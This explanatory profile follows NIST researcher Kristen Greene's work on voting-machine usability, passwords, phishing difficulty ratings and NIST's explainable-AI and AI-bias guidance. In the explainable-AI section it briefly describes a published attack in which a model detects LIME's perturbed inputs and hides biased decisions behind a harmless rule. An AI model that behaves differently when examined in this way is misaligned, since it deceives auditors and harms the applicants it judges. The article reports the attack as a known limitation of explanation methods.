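# Kristen K. Greene: from human factors research to AI trustworthiness work at NIST

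## Who is Kristen Greene, and what did the early voting research teach?

Kristen K. Greene is a cognitive scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. She has studied how people cope with voting machines, passwords, phishing emails and, more recently, artificial intelligence. She began by timing voters in mock elections and later co-wrote NIST documents on AI bias and AI evaluation.

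NIST develops measurements, tests and guidance. Most of the guidance is voluntary, and NIST does not regulate companies, so its influence depends on other organizations adopting its methods. Greene's field is human factors, the study of how people's perception, memory and action fit the systems they use, and how to design systems to suit them. When many people make the same mistake with a machine, a human factors researcher suspects the machine's design. Usability, a narrower idea, is how effectively, efficiently and satisfactorily particular people can reach their goals with a system in a given setting.

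According to the biography on NIST's *Human-Centered Technologies Group Staff* page, Greene has done research at the University of South Carolina's attention and perception laboratory, a usability testing facility at NASA's Johnson Space Center, and Rice University's computer-human interaction laboratory in Houston, and now does research at NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. She holds an M.A. and a Ph.D. in cognitive psychology from Rice. She was in Rice's psychology department in 2006 and had moved to NIST by August 2013. NIST describes her work there as usability and human factors research for its public safety communications and cybersecurity programmes. The biography doesn't mention AI, although NIST's *Search Publications by* page lists AI reports from 2022, 2024 and 2025 among her 57 publications.

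### Mock elections at Rice

Greene's first published research was on voting. After the disputed count in Florida in 2000, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which gave states money to replace old voting equipment. Many states bought direct recording electronic machines (DREs), computers on which people vote directly. According to figures collected in *The Usability of Electronic Voting Machines and How Votes Can Be Changed*, a Rice dissertation (Everett, 2007), 10% of US counties used DREs in 2000 and 34% in 2006. Nobody had shown that DREs were easier for the average voter to use than paper, punch cards or lever machines, and there was little data on the older methods for comparison.

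Michael D. Byrne, Sarah P. Everett and Greene, all then in Rice's psychology department, set out to supply that baseline with a grant from the National Science Foundation. NIST's role was indirect. The team used three measures that NIST had recommended for voting systems: efficiency, effectiveness and satisfaction. Efficiency is the effort a voter spends, usually measured as time. Effectiveness is whether the voter completes a ballot that matches their intentions, usually measured as errors. The team measured satisfaction with the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire that combines people's ratings of ten statements about a system, each from one to five, into a single score.

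Their first experiment, in 2006, compared three styles of paper ballot. Participants made errors on slightly under 4% of races and took about the same time with each style, but they liked the "bubble" ballot best. They were Rice undergraduates, so they may have preferred it because they were used to standardised tests, which look similar.

Greene, Byrne and Everett therefore widened the sample in *A Comparison of Usability Between Voting Methods*, also from 2006. They recruited 36 people aged 18 to 56, 23 of them from the larger Houston population. Each person voted three times on the same 27 contests (21 offices with fictional candidates and six propositions), using a bubble ballot, an open-response paper ballot and a mechanical lever machine bought at auction from a Texas county. Some participants received a list telling them exactly how to vote, so any departure from the list was an error.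 The others got a voter guide or nothing, and the researchers counted an error when one of their three ballots disagreed with the other two.

Voting times did not differ reliably between the methods. Neither did error rates, which were 1.2% of contests on the open-response ballot, 0.9% on the bubble ballot and 0.7% on the lever machine. An overall rate of 0.9% sounds harmless until one counts whole ballots: 17 of the 108 ballots, nearly 16%, contained at least one error. The arithmetic is simple. If errors strike independently with probability 0.009 per contest, the chance that a 27-contest ballot contains at least one is

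$$1-(1-0.009)^{27}\approx 0.22.$$

The observed share was a little lower, as would be expected if some voters made several mistakes on one ballot. The methods differed clearly only in satisfaction. The bubble ballot again scored highest, this time with a more varied group, and the lever machine scored lowest.

A sample of 36 is too small to show that two methods are equally accurate, and the next study did find a difference. Byrne, Greene and Everett (2007) added punch cards and found that paper ballots produced fewer errors than the other methods. The effect varied with the voter's age, and older people tended to have more trouble with lever machines. Completion times again did not differ. Across the three studies, between 11% and 26% of ballots contained at least one error, a high rate for equipment that Americans had used for decades.

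### Why a popular machine need not be an accurate one

Everett, Greene and colleagues (2008) then tested a prototype DRE against the older methods. The team also included Byrne, Dan S. Wallach, Kyle Derr, Daniel Sandler and Ted Torous. They found little difference in speed or accuracy, but participants were much more satisfied with the electronic machine. The bubble ballot still scored well but was no longer the favourite. According to a blog summary of the study, *Paper from CHI 2008* (2009), each participant used the DRE and one older method, and the preference for the DRE held regardless of age or computer experience.

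A satisfaction questionnaire can only pick up problems that voters noticed, which is why people could prefer a machine that did not help them vote more accurately. Someone who selects the wrong candidate without noticing will still report an easy and confident experience. In two experiments in Everett's dissertation, the voting software altered the review screen, which lists a voter's choices before the ballot is cast, by adding or removing races or switching candidates. More than 60% of participants did not notice. An election official who chose equipment based on voters' preferences would have chosen the DRE and gained no accuracy.

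Satisfaction is still useful when measured alongside errors, because voters who have grown fond of a DRE may resent a return to paper, and officials need to know that. A 2008 evaluation by a separate team, led by Paul Herrnson, similarly found that voters had relatively high confidence in commercial DREs, even though roughly 20% of them cast ballots that were not completely accurate. That study used its own questionnaire and asked people to change votes they had chosen freely, which is not how most people vote, so its figures are not exactly comparable with Rice's. Byrne (2017) was still critical of voting systems in *Improving voting systems' user-friendliness, reliability, & security*, writing that research had shown many were less usable and less secure than they should be, and that replacing old equipment with computers would not be enough to fix this.

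### A ballot that led voters to skip races

Most DREs of the period took voters through the ballot one race at a time, whereas paper ballots and web pages let people jump around. *How To Build an Undervoting Machine* (Greene, Byrne and Goggin, 2013) examined what would happen if a DRE did the same. Greene had joined NIST by the time the paper appeared, but this too was Rice work. The paper lists her under Rice, with her NIST post in a footnote, and the same National Science Foundation grant funded it. Stephen N. Goggin was at the University of California. The experiment was older than the paper, since *Paper from CHI 2008* had described what looks like the same one in March 2009.

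The researchers recruited 64 people from the Houston area, aged 18 to 77. Half used a sequential DRE, which showed every race in turn. The other half used a "direct access" DRE, which opened on a page listing all 27 contests as links and let the voter go to the final screen at any time. Everyone voted on the DRE, then on paper, punch cards or a lever machine, then on the DRE again. A quarter of the participants made their own choices using a voter guide, while the rest followed lists, some of which included races to leave blank. Greene and colleagues found a far larger gap between the two designs than they had expected.

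| Measure | Sequential DRE | Direct access DRE |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to vote, free choice | 453 seconds | 205 seconds |
| Errors of all kinds, per race | 1.3% | 14.5% |
| Races omitted by mistake | 0.2% | 13.1% |
| People who cast a ballot too soon | 0 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| People who failed to cast a ballot | 2 of 32 | 4 of 32 |
| Races skipped on purpose, free choice | 0.7% | 45.4% |

The direct access machine was fast mainly because people voted in so few races. Several pressed "Record Vote" before making any choice. The design let people leave without voting, but it did not confuse them about candidates, since wrong choices were about equally common on the two machines (1.1% and 1.2%). Greene and colleagues suspected that having to look at each race prompts people to consider it. They doubted that a warning about blank races would help much, because many voters leave some races blank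 on purpose and would expect the warning.

The 45% figure for deliberate skipping rests on only about eight people, those who chose freely on the direct access machine, so the true rate could be quite different. Still, the difference between the machines is so large that it is hard to attribute to chance. Deliberate skipping may not be a fault, since a voter who knows nothing about the candidates for a county office may have good reason to abstain. Greene and colleagues left open whether a voting machine should discourage that. The mistaken omissions are a fault in either case. Participants also gave the direct access machine lower satisfaction scores than the sequential one, so the questionnaire and the error count agreed, unlike in 2008.

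The same experiment tested a second stand-in for accuracy. Because real ballots are secret, political scientists cannot count true errors, so they use the "residual vote", which is the number of ballots with too many marks in a race plus the number with none. This measure counts deliberate abstentions as errors and misses every vote for the wrong candidate. In the mock election, where the researchers knew what each voter intended, the average residual vote was close to the average true error rate, but the two were not reliably correlated across individual voters. With only eight voters per machine choosing freely, the test could hardly have detected a moderate correlation, so the finding relies on a 2009 study by Bryan Campbell and Byrne that had reached the same result. If it holds, the residual vote can reveal a large problem across a county but cannot identify which ballots contain errors.

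### Election experts on verifiable voting

Based on these findings, Greene, Byrne and Goggin warned against deploying even a small change to voting procedure without testing it on voters. The untested changes they had in mind included "end-to-end verifiable" systems, which use cryptography to let people check that their votes counted. Greene returned to the subject at NIST more than a decade later.

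Such a system offers three checks. While voting, a person can get evidence that their encrypted vote matches their choices. Afterwards, they can use a code to find that encrypted vote on a public list. Anyone with the skill can also write a program to confirm that the published total includes every encrypted vote, without learning how any individual voted. Under the federal Voluntary Voting System Guidelines adopted in 2021, using such a system is one of two ways to make an election auditable (the other relies on paper records), but there is no federal procedure yet for evaluating these systems. Four small US elections have used them, most recently in College Park, Maryland, in 2023.

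*U.S. Election Expert Perspectives on End-to-end Verifiable Voting Systems* (Haney, Dawkins and colleagues, February 2026) reports what 33 election experts said about these systems in interviews. Julie M. Haney, Shanée Dawkins, Mary F. Theofanos, Greene and Jody L. Jacobs were at NIST, and Sandra Spickard Prettyman and Kristin L. Kelly Koskey were at the firm Cultural Catalyst. Another federal agency, which supports election officials, paid for the work. Greene is listed fifth of the seven, but first on an earlier account of the same interviews, *Perspectives on E2EV* (Greene, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025).

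The team held 32 interviews between March and June 2024, averaging about 48 minutes. Nine of the experts specialised in cybersecurity, nine in running or supporting elections, eight in accessibility and seven in usability. Even among these experts, understanding of end-to-end verifiability varied. When asked to describe it, 22 gave a reasonable if sometimes incomplete account and five gave one that was partly wrong. Four of those five misunderstood ballot secrecy, which suggests that explaining the system to the public may be difficult.

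Opinion was split. Supporters liked the prospect of giving voters evidence instead of reassurance, and thought that universities, news organisations or parties could each run their own check of the count. Doubters said that many voters would skip the later check, which is optional. They also said that the system can detect a discrepancy but cannot explain or repair it, so a small fault, or a voter's faulty memory, could make a sound election look compromised. Several said that existing designs rely on paper codes that blind voters cannot read. Six of the nine cybersecurity experts had doubts about whether the technology would work in practice. One cybersecurity expert told Haney and colleagues, "You can't create voter confidence with math." The usability experts were largely negative.

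The most damaging objection is that this kind of verification does not address what voters distrust. Several experts said that most people already believe their own vote is counted correctly and worry instead about ineligible votes. Most of the 33 experts did not see verification as the main answer to declining trust, though several thought it could reassure some voters as one measure among others.

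These are the opinions of people whom the researchers found partly through their own contacts. The sample included former election administrators but no serving ones, and the interviews took place before the 2024 election. Evidence from voters is mixed. In laboratory tests of early systems, some of them run by Byrne and Wallach, people struggled to cast votes and seldom verified them, but voters interviewed as they left the polls in the small real elections were mostly positive. Those exit interviews did not cover later attempts to check ballots at home. Haney and colleagues recommended new usability studies of current systems and research with serving election officials before any decision on wider adoption.

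## What did Greene's research on passwords and phishing find?

In NIST's *Staff Spotlight*, an interview from early in the coronavirus pandemic, Greene said she came to NIST around 2011 to work on its voting project and later moved into usable security. This field studies security measures that people can follow correctly in practice. As in the mock elections, she and her colleagues gave people realistic tasks and counted their errors.

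### Simulating a finger on a touchscreen

One of Greene's early NIST projects was a simulated touchscreen user built on ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought-Rational), a program that imitates a person carrying out a task. ACT-R assigns a time to each step of seeing, remembering and moving, so a researcher can predict how long a task will take before recruiting anyone to try it. *Initial ACT-R Extensions for User Modeling in the Mobile Touchscreen Domain* (Greene and Tamborello, 2013) describes ACT-Touch, an extension that adds taps, swipes, pinches, rotations and a virtual touchscreen.

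ACT-Touch predicts two times for each gesture, one for preparing the movement and one for making it. For aimed movements, ACT-R uses Fitts's law, a long-established formula in which the time depends on the distance to the target, $D$, and the target's width, $W$:

$$T=b\log_2\left(\frac{D}{W}+0.5\right)$$

Researchers estimate the constant $b$ from experiments. Small, distant buttons take the longest to hit. In *ACT-Touch Reference Manual, Working Draft*, Greene and Tamborello (2013) described the predicted gesture times as theoretical claims, which means experiments could still prove them wrong.

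Greene and Tamborello applied the model to a problem from earlier usability tests, in which people setting up a biometric sensor on a tablet sometimes missed a button. A fingertip is large compared with an onscreen button, so a slightly misaimed tap can miss. In the model, these small slips combined with flaws in the interface to disrupt the whole task. They used the result to improve both the interface and the model. However, they were explaining errors they already knew about, which is an easier test of the model than predicting new ones.

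### Passwords on desktops and phones

Organizations with strict security often issue random passwords that mix capitals, digits and symbols. In *Character Strings, Memory and Passwords*, Stanton and Greene (2014) studied how people memorise and type such passwords at a desktop computer. They tested 30 people from the Washington area, seven of whom ran out of time, and colleagues at University College London tested another 45. Each person memorised ten random strings of six to 14 characters, one after another, and typed each string ten times with asterisks hiding the text.

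Learning and typing a six-character string took about two and a half minutes on average. A 14-character string took about eight minutes in Washington and five in London, where most participants were students. In both groups the time rose more steeply beyond eight characters. The participants made 1,027 errors, roughly one for every five entries in Washington and one for every eight in London. Wrong capitalization accounted for 45% of the errors. Stanton and Greene concluded that some organizations might need to relax the common rule of locking an account after three failed attempts.

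Greene, Melissa Gallagher of Rice, and Brian Stanton and Paul Lee of NIST then repeated the experiment on touchscreens in *I Can't Type That!* (2014). Participants used an iPhone 4S or an iPad 2 and again learned ten passwords, typed each one ten times and took a surprise recall test. Performance varied with the device and the participant's age. In *Tap On, Tap Off*, Greene, Franklin and Kelsey (2015) reported that switching between onscreen keyboards significantly slowed people down and introduced errors.

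They also compared 2,100 errors on the smartphone with 513 on the desktop. The desktop figure is about half of the 1,027 errors in the original study, so it appears to be the average of that study's two groups. Raw totals also depend on how many people were typing, so the fourfold gap is not a ratio of error rates. The type of error is a better guide. Hitting a neighbouring key was significantly more common on the phone than on the tablet, as expected with smaller keys, and more than twice as common on the phone as on the desktop.

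The keyboard problem is easy to see with one of the test passwords, 5c2'Qe. An iPhone shows letters, digits and further symbols on separate keyboards. To enter the password, a person must:

1. open the number keyboard and tap 5;
2. return to the letters and tap c;
3. open the number keyboard again and tap 2 and the apostrophe;
4. return to the letters, press shift, and tap Q and e.

That makes 11 taps for six characters, compared with seven key presses on a desktop keyboard, counting shift. The order of the characters matters more than the length. The eight-character password m3)61fHw also takes 11 taps because its digits and symbol are next to each other.

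### What an easier password costs in security

Greene, Kelsey and Franklin (2016), in *Measuring the Usability and Security of Permuted Passwords on Mobile Platforms*, proposed rearranging random passwords so that capitals come first, then lowercase letters, digits and symbols. The example becomes Qce52' and needs eight taps. Rearranging makes the password more predictable, though, since many random passwords turn into the same rearranged one. For a password with $U$ capitals, $L$ lowercase letters, $N$ digits and $S$ symbols, and $n$ characters in all, the number that collapse into one is

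$$\frac{n!}{U!\,L!\,N!\,S!}.$$

For 5c2'Qe this is $6!/(1!\,2!\,2!\,1!)=180$. If the generator is equally likely to produce every order, Qce52' is now 180 times as likely to come up as any one of the originals. Security researchers measure such losses in bits, and each bit lost halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. A factor of 180 is a loss of about 7.5 bits.

The loss grows with length. In simulations by Greene and colleagues, a random 14-character password lost 20.4 bits on average, which five extra lowercase letters would restore. They also calculated that 20 random lowercase letters, which can be typed without switching keyboards, are about as hard to guess as 14 random characters of all kinds.

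Rearranging the passwords certainly saves taps, but its effect on errors was still a prediction, because nobody had yet measured people's errors with the rearranged passwords. In another experiment, people using phones, tablets and desktops rated 14-character rearranged passwords as easier to type than ten-character originals, though the voting studies had shown that such ratings don't always match accuracy. *A Large-Scale Survey of Password Entry Practices on Non-Desktop Devices* (2024) draws on Greene's touchscreen research in its case for password generators that take the device into account.

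Counting password errors does not show whether people forgot a capital letter or fumbled the shift key. To study this, Greene and Tamborello, in *Password Entry Errors*, simulated a person rehearsing the password q80<U/C2mv. A model that simulated only memory sometimes swapped the two symbols, as real participants had, but it never failed to capitalise a letter. ACT-R, the modelling framework they used, could not type capitals at all, so they added a shift key and random typing slips. These additions made it possible to test the two explanations against each other, but the researchers had not yet done so.

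### From ambiguous rules to national guidelines

Users can break a password rule while trying to obey it when its wording is unclear. In *Must I, Can I? I Don't Understand Your Ambiguous Password Rules* (2017), Greene and Yee-Yin Choong, a NIST colleague, asked 60 people to interpret rules modelled on real ones. Participants picked out the characters they thought a rule allowed and judged whether sample passwords complied. Their answers changed with the wording. "Symbols", "special characters", "punctuation marks" and "non-alphanumeric" each suggested a different set of characters, and partial lists ending in "etc." caused further confusion. Organizations could prevent these mistakes by listing every permitted character.

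Greene, Choong and Mary Theofanos also helped write NIST's Digital Identity Guidelines (the SP 800-63 series). Federal agencies must follow them for their online services, and many other organizations use them voluntarily. NIST lists Greene as a co-author of three volumes, which cover identity proofing, authentication and the sharing of logins between systems. The password rules are in the authentication volume, which has 12 authors, so they cannot be credited to her alone.

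The previous edition, from 2013, included a formula for estimating the strength of a user-chosen password. It gave four bits for the first character and two for each of the next seven, so an eight-character password scored 18. A rule requiring capitals and non-alphabetic characters added six more bits. Greene, Kelsey and Franklin noted in their 2016 report that outside researchers had found no relation between this score and how easily attackers guessed real passwords. People tend to meet composition rules like this in predictable ways, such as putting the capital first and a digit last.

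Revision 3, published in 2017, abandoned that approach. It advised agencies not to require mixtures of character types, and not to make people change passwords on a schedule but only when there was evidence that someone had stolen them. Agencies had to reject common or previously leaked passwords and accept long ones. The current version, Revision 4, replaced it in 2025. It prohibits agencies from requiring character mixtures or scheduled changes, and requires at least 15 characters for a password used without a second form of authentication.

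Stanton and Greene based their warning about length on tests of random strings. A phrase made of ordinary words is far easier to remember and type, so a 15-character minimum need not conflict with their warning. Greene, Kelsey and Franklin had also explored trading complexity for length on phones, although their calculations applied only to random passwords.

### Why staff clicked

A phishing email impersonates a trustworthy sender to make the recipient click a link, open an attachment or reveal a password. Many organizations send harmless imitations to their own staff, record who clicks and train those who do. Managers often treat the click rate as a measure of how well the training works.

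In *User Context: An Explanatory Variable in Phishing Susceptibility* (2018), Greene, Michelle Steves, Theofanos and Jennifer Kostick studied four and a half years of results from phishing exercises in one NIST unit of about 70 people. After each of the last three exercises, they asked staff why they had or had not clicked.

Staff who clicked on phishing emails noticed different details from those who didn't, and people interpreted the same details differently depending on whether the email's premise matched their work. An unexpected invoice, for example, looks odd to someone who never handles invoices but routine to someone who pays them. Those who clicked tended to worry about the consequences of not responding, while those who didn't click worried about downloading malicious software. Some people therefore clicked because they were being conscientious rather than careless.

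The study used real work email, which gives its findings an advantage over laboratory studies in which participants know they are being tested. But the unit was so small that one person's click changed the click rate by about 1.4 percentage points. People's later explanations of their own behaviour can also be unreliable.

### How the Phish Scale works

If click rates depend on how well an email matches people's work, a rise from one exercise to the next may only mean that the second email was harder to spot. In *A Phish Scale*, Steves, Greene and Theofanos (2019) proposed rating how hard each email is to spot so that managers could allow for the difference. They published a fuller version in 2020 as *Categorizing human phishing difficulty*. The rating has three steps.

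A cue is anything visible in the email that could reveal that it is phishing, such as a spelling mistake, a mismatched sender address, a missing logo, a generic greeting or a threat. One to eight cues count as "few", nine to 14 as "some" and 15 or more as "many". Fewer cues make a phishing email harder to detect.

To rate the email's premise, the rater gives zero, two, four, six or eight points for each of five questions. The first four are whether the email imitates a workplace process, whether it is relevant to the recipients' work, whether it fits other current events, and whether people would fear the consequences of not clicking. The fifth is whether recipients have had training or warnings about this kind of email, and the rater subtracts those points. A total of 18 or more is a high match with the recipients' work, 11 to 17 is medium, and 10 or less is low.

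**Combine the two.** The rater looks up the difficulty in a grid:

| Cues | High match | Medium match | Low match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Suppose researchers at an institute receive an email from "Travel Office" a week after a large conference. It opens "Dear colleague" and asks them to confirm their receipts through a link by Friday or lose their reimbursement. A careful reader could find seven cues, which counts as "few": an outside sender address, a link whose text doesn't match its destination, the generic greeting, the deadline, the threat of losing money, the missing logo and the lack of a named sender.

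The premise resembles the institute's real claims process (eight points), and most researchers travel for work (six). It fits the recent conference (four), and recipients would not want to lose the money (six). The institute once sent a general warning about fake invoices, so the rater subtracts two. The total is 22, a high match, and the email is very difficult to detect.

Suppose the same email goes to laboratory technicians who never travel. The rater might give two points for the process, none for relevance or the conference, and two for the consequences, then subtract two for the warning. The total is two, a low match, and the email is only moderately difficult to detect. A 20% click rate would be more worrying among the technicians than among the researchers.

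### How well the scale holds up

Dawkins, Greene and Jacobs wrote in *The New NIST Phish Scale, Revealing Why End Users Click* (2020) that the scale grew out of more than four years of NIST's own training data. Steves and colleagues found that it performed well on their set of emails but wrote that it still needed testing on a wider variety. Such testing was important because a scale will usually fit the data that inspired it. The premise scores also depend on judgement, and two raters may disagree about whether an email deserves four points or six. Shanée Dawkins and Jody Jacobs continued the work at NIST and published a user guide in 2023.

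In a much larger test outside NIST, Andrew Rozema and James C. Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, used the scale to grade emails sent to more than 12,000 employees of a US financial technology firm. Employees clicked on 7% of the easy emails and 15% of the hard ones. The ratings therefore predicted behaviour at a very different organization, but only on average, since most people did not click even on the hard emails.

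In the same experiment, training had no significant effect on how often employees clicked or reported an email. In the *Staff Spotlight* interview, Greene had criticised companies that punish staff for repeated clicks and urged them to concentrate on education. The 2025 result gives less reason to expect that education alone will lower click rates, but it does not make punishment any fairer. The effect of difficulty also strengthens the case against judging staff by raw click rates.

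### Interviews and a survey of first responders

Greene also worked on a large NIST study of how police, firefighters, paramedics and emergency dispatchers communicate. The United States was building a national broadband network to supplement their radios, and NIST wanted to know what first responders needed before companies designed new devices for it. The team, which included Theofanos, Choong, Steves and Dawkins, first interviewed nearly 200 responders about their work and their problems with existing technology, which showed why those problems mattered in particular jobs. They then used the answers to write a nationwide survey, completed by more than 7,000 people, to find out how widespread the problems were. NIST lists Greene as first author on two of the resulting reports, one on rural responders (2019) and one on the survey's methods (2020).

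## What did Greene work on in NIST's explainable AI and AI bias guidance?

Greene co-authored two NIST documents on AI, from 2021 and 2022. The first proposes what people should expect of an AI system that explains its decisions, and the second covers finding and reducing bias. She is listed fifth of seven authors on the first and third of six on the second.

### Four principles and one refused loan

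Many AI systems make decisions by combining a vast number of values learned from past data, so even their developers may be unable to explain a particular answer. Explainable AI is the attempt to build systems that give reasons or evidence for their outputs. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) proposed four properties that such a system should have, and used loan decisions as one example.

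Suppose a bank's system scores each application and approves those with at least 60 points. One applicant scores 52, and the bank sends them a refusal letter.

The first principle, "explanation", requires only that the system give some evidence or reason for its output or for how it works. It sets no standard for the quality of the explanation, so a letter containing only a reason code would satisfy it.

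An explanation is "meaningful" if the person who receives it can understand it. Most loan applicants would understand "your debts are too high for your income". The bank's engineers would need more detail, such as the weight the model gives to each fact, and a regulator might want to know how the bank chose its data.

"Explanation accuracy" means that the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced its output. The bank's letter could be clear but inaccurate. Suppose it blames the applicant's debts, which lowered the score by three points, when living in a ZIP code where earlier borrowers defaulted lowered it by 12. An applicant who pays off the debts and reapplies will score 55 and be refused again. Without the ZIP code penalty, the original score would have been 64, enough for the loan. Explanation accuracy is separate from the accuracy of the decision, so the bank may be right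 that the applicant would default and still give the wrong reason for refusing the loan.

The last principle, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its answer. If the bank built its model from the records of salaried employees and this applicant is self-employed, the system should flag the mismatch instead of making a decision.

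The second and third principles can conflict. A complete list of the model's weights would be accurate but useless to most applicants, and a one-line reason leaves out details. Phillips and colleagues therefore let the level of detail vary with the audience and the purpose. They point out that a tornado warning should be short even though it omits the meteorology.

### When the explanation does not match the model

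Some models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough for a person to read directly. For other models, developers often use a second program to produce an explanation afterwards. One widely used program, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of an application, runs them through the model, fits a simple formula to the outputs, and uses the formula's weights as the explanation.

However, the formula describes the model's answers and may not show how the model reached them. Phillips and colleagues cite an attack by a team led by Dylan Slack that exploited this limitation. LIME's altered copies differ slightly from real applications, so a dishonest developer can build a system that recognises the copies and applies a harmless rule to them, while judging real applicants by a biased one. LIME's formula then describes the harmless rule. Phillips and colleagues also cite the computer scientist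 Cynthia Rudin, who argues that developers should avoid opaque models in high-stakes decisions unless they can prove that no readable model is as accurate.

Researchers can test an explanation by removing the inputs it identifies as important and measuring how much the output changes, or by retraining the model without those inputs. But in 2021 such measures were still under development, and Phillips and colleagues found little work on testing knowledge limits. In comments on a 2020 draft, IEEE-USA, which represents American engineers, had asked NIST to define "accuracy" fully. The final version distinguishes the accuracy of explanations from the accuracy of decisions but deliberately leaves the choice of measure open.

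The four principles have no thresholds, unlike the Phish Scale, so an auditor could not use them alone to pass or fail the bank's letter. Phillips and colleagues presented the principles as a roadmap for later measurement, which is a reasonable aim for a first report, but someone still has to develop the tests.

Meaningfulness is easier to measure, and the methods resemble usability testing. Some researchers show people an explanation, ask them to predict the system's decision on a new case, and record their errors and time. Others ask people how satisfied they are with the explanation. The first method is safer, since satisfaction was not a reliable guide to accuracy in the voting studies. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that could discuss its explanation with a user. Chatbots now do this routinely, which may make explanations easier to follow but does not make them accurate.

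### How well people explain their own decisions

Phillips and colleagues also applied the four principles to people and concluded that people's explanations of their own judgements are "largely unreliable". In experiments on "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. People are also poor at reporting which facial features they use to recognise someone. Experts may find it especially hard to explain their judgements, because skilled judgement becomes automatic with practice, and putting it into words can impair it. Listeners may misunderstand even a sincere explanation. Jurors, for example, misunderstand most of the ways forensic scientists present evidence.

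The evidence on knowledge limits is more favourable. Most people misjudge their ability relative to others, but their confidence in a particular decision predicts better than chance whether it is right.

Haga and Vickers, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, objected to this comparison when they reviewed the draft. They wrote that it focused on human weaknesses, mixed up studies of novices and experts, and offered no way to measure an AI system against a person. They added that many AI systems are not meant to imitate human decisions. The final version still has no such measure. The comparison does support the more modest point that a bank replacing its loan officers with software should not assume the officers' stated reasons were their real ones.

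### What changed between the draft and the final version

In August 2020, NIST released *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)*, by P. Jonathon Phillips, an electronic engineer, and Carina Hahn, Peter Fontana, David Broniatowski and Mark Przybocki. Greene and Amy Yates joined them as authors on the final version in September 2021. Phillips, Yates and Hahn had already worked together on a 2018 study comparing people with face recognition algorithms.

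The comparison with people was already in the draft, though Greene's background might suggest that it came from her. Nextgov's *NIST Releases Core Principles to Judge 'Explainable AI'* (2020) quoted the "largely unreliable" finding a year before her name appeared on the report.

The kinds of explanation changed more clearly. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *Can AI Explain Itself?*, the draft proposed five types, including explanations that benefit the user and explanations meant to win acceptance from society. IEEE-USA called these definitions circular and asked NIST to replace them. The body of the final version instead describes an explanation by its purpose and its style, which covers level of detail, format and how far the user can question it. This puts more weight on how people use explanations, although the abstract still mentions "five categories". The final version doesn't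 record who wrote which passage, so it doesn't show whether Greene or Yates contributed the new material.

In a separate report, *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the systems engineer Broniatowski drew a related distinction between explaining an output and interpreting it. Explaining an output means describing the mechanism that produced it, while interpreting it means saying what it signifies for the person who must act on it. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. Engineers usually need the explanation to fix a fault, whereas most users need the interpretation. Someone refused a loan may need both, because US credit rules require lenders to accurately describe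 the factors they scored.

### Three kinds of bias in one hiring system

The second document, *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), takes a sociotechnical approach, which considers a technology together with the people and institutions that build and use it. Schwartz and colleagues argued that efforts to reduce AI bias had concentrated on data and algorithms and neglected two other sources of bias.

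Suppose an engineering firm trains a program on ten years of its hiring records and uses it to rank new applicants. The firm has always favoured people with unbroken careers, which disadvantages women who took time off to raise children. This is systemic bias, in which an institution's rules and habits favour some groups over others. The program will learn this bias from the records even if nobody at the firm intended it.

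Statistical bias is a consistent error that arises when the data do not represent the people the system will judge. If the firm's records include few applicants over 50, the program may misjudge older applicants more often, even if the firm treated those few fairly. Human bias occurs when a recruiter sees the program's ranking before reading the applications, then reads them looking for reasons to agree with it. If the firm later retrains the program on the recruiter's choices, each kind of bias can reinforce the others.

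### Guidance on data and testing

Schwartz and colleagues write that developers too often start from whatever data are available, and advise them to ask first whether suitable data exist for the task. Deleting race and sex from the records is not enough, because a ZIP code can reveal a person's race and browsing history can reveal their gender. Accurate data can also lead to wrong predictions. One system used past medical spending to predict who would need care, and it badly underestimated the needs of African Americans, who had spent less partly because they had less access to care.

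Schwartz and colleagues recommend testing AI systems under realistic conditions, reporting results separately for each group of users, and continuing to check the systems after release. Reading the code may reveal little about bias. In one case they describe, an advertisement for careers in science and engineering reached over 20% more men than women, although it was meant to attract women. The algorithm was only minimising cost, and advertisers pay more to reach women.

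The guidance is most concrete where it draws on employment law. If a hiring program shortlists 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, women's selection rate is 70% of men's. Federal agencies have generally treated a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. This comparison can miss a person whose disability makes the assessment unsuitable, even when disabled applicants as a group do well.

Different measures of fairness can also conflict. Take two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 suitable people in group A and 20 in group B. The program shortlists 80% of the suitable people in each group, and 80% of those it shortlists in each group are suitable:

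| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable people shortlisted | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unsuitable people shortlisted | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Share of the shortlist that is suitable | 80% | 80% |

The program treats the groups alike in the first and last rows, but in the middle row an unsuitable person in group A is four times as likely to get an interview. An imperfect program cannot equalise all three rows if the groups contain different proportions of suitable people.

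Schwartz and colleagues let the choice of measure depend on the context, which is defensible because the consequences of each mistake differ between hiring and medicine. But two firms could then test the same program and reach opposite verdicts, so the guidance is too general to serve as a standard. Schwartz and colleagues called it a first step and promised more detailed guidance. In November of the same year, NIST (2022) described a follow-on project that would apply the approach to one kind of decision, whether to grant credit.

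### Why a human reviewer may not correct the system

Many organizations and regulators rely on a "human in the loop", a person who checks the system's output before anyone acts on it. Schwartz and colleagues warn that this often fails. Reviewers have biases, and being aware of a bias does not reliably remove it. They may also defer to the software because its numbers seem more objective than their own judgement. Some selectively accept scores that confirm what they already believed.

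The recruiter in the example knows about hiring but probably had no part in designing the program and has no training in how it can go wrong. The developers may assume that recruiters' methods are better tested than they are. Each side then relies on the other to catch mistakes. Reva Schwartz, a research scientist in NIST's trustworthy AI programme, described the open question to FedScoop: "Do their biases attenuate each other or amplify each other".

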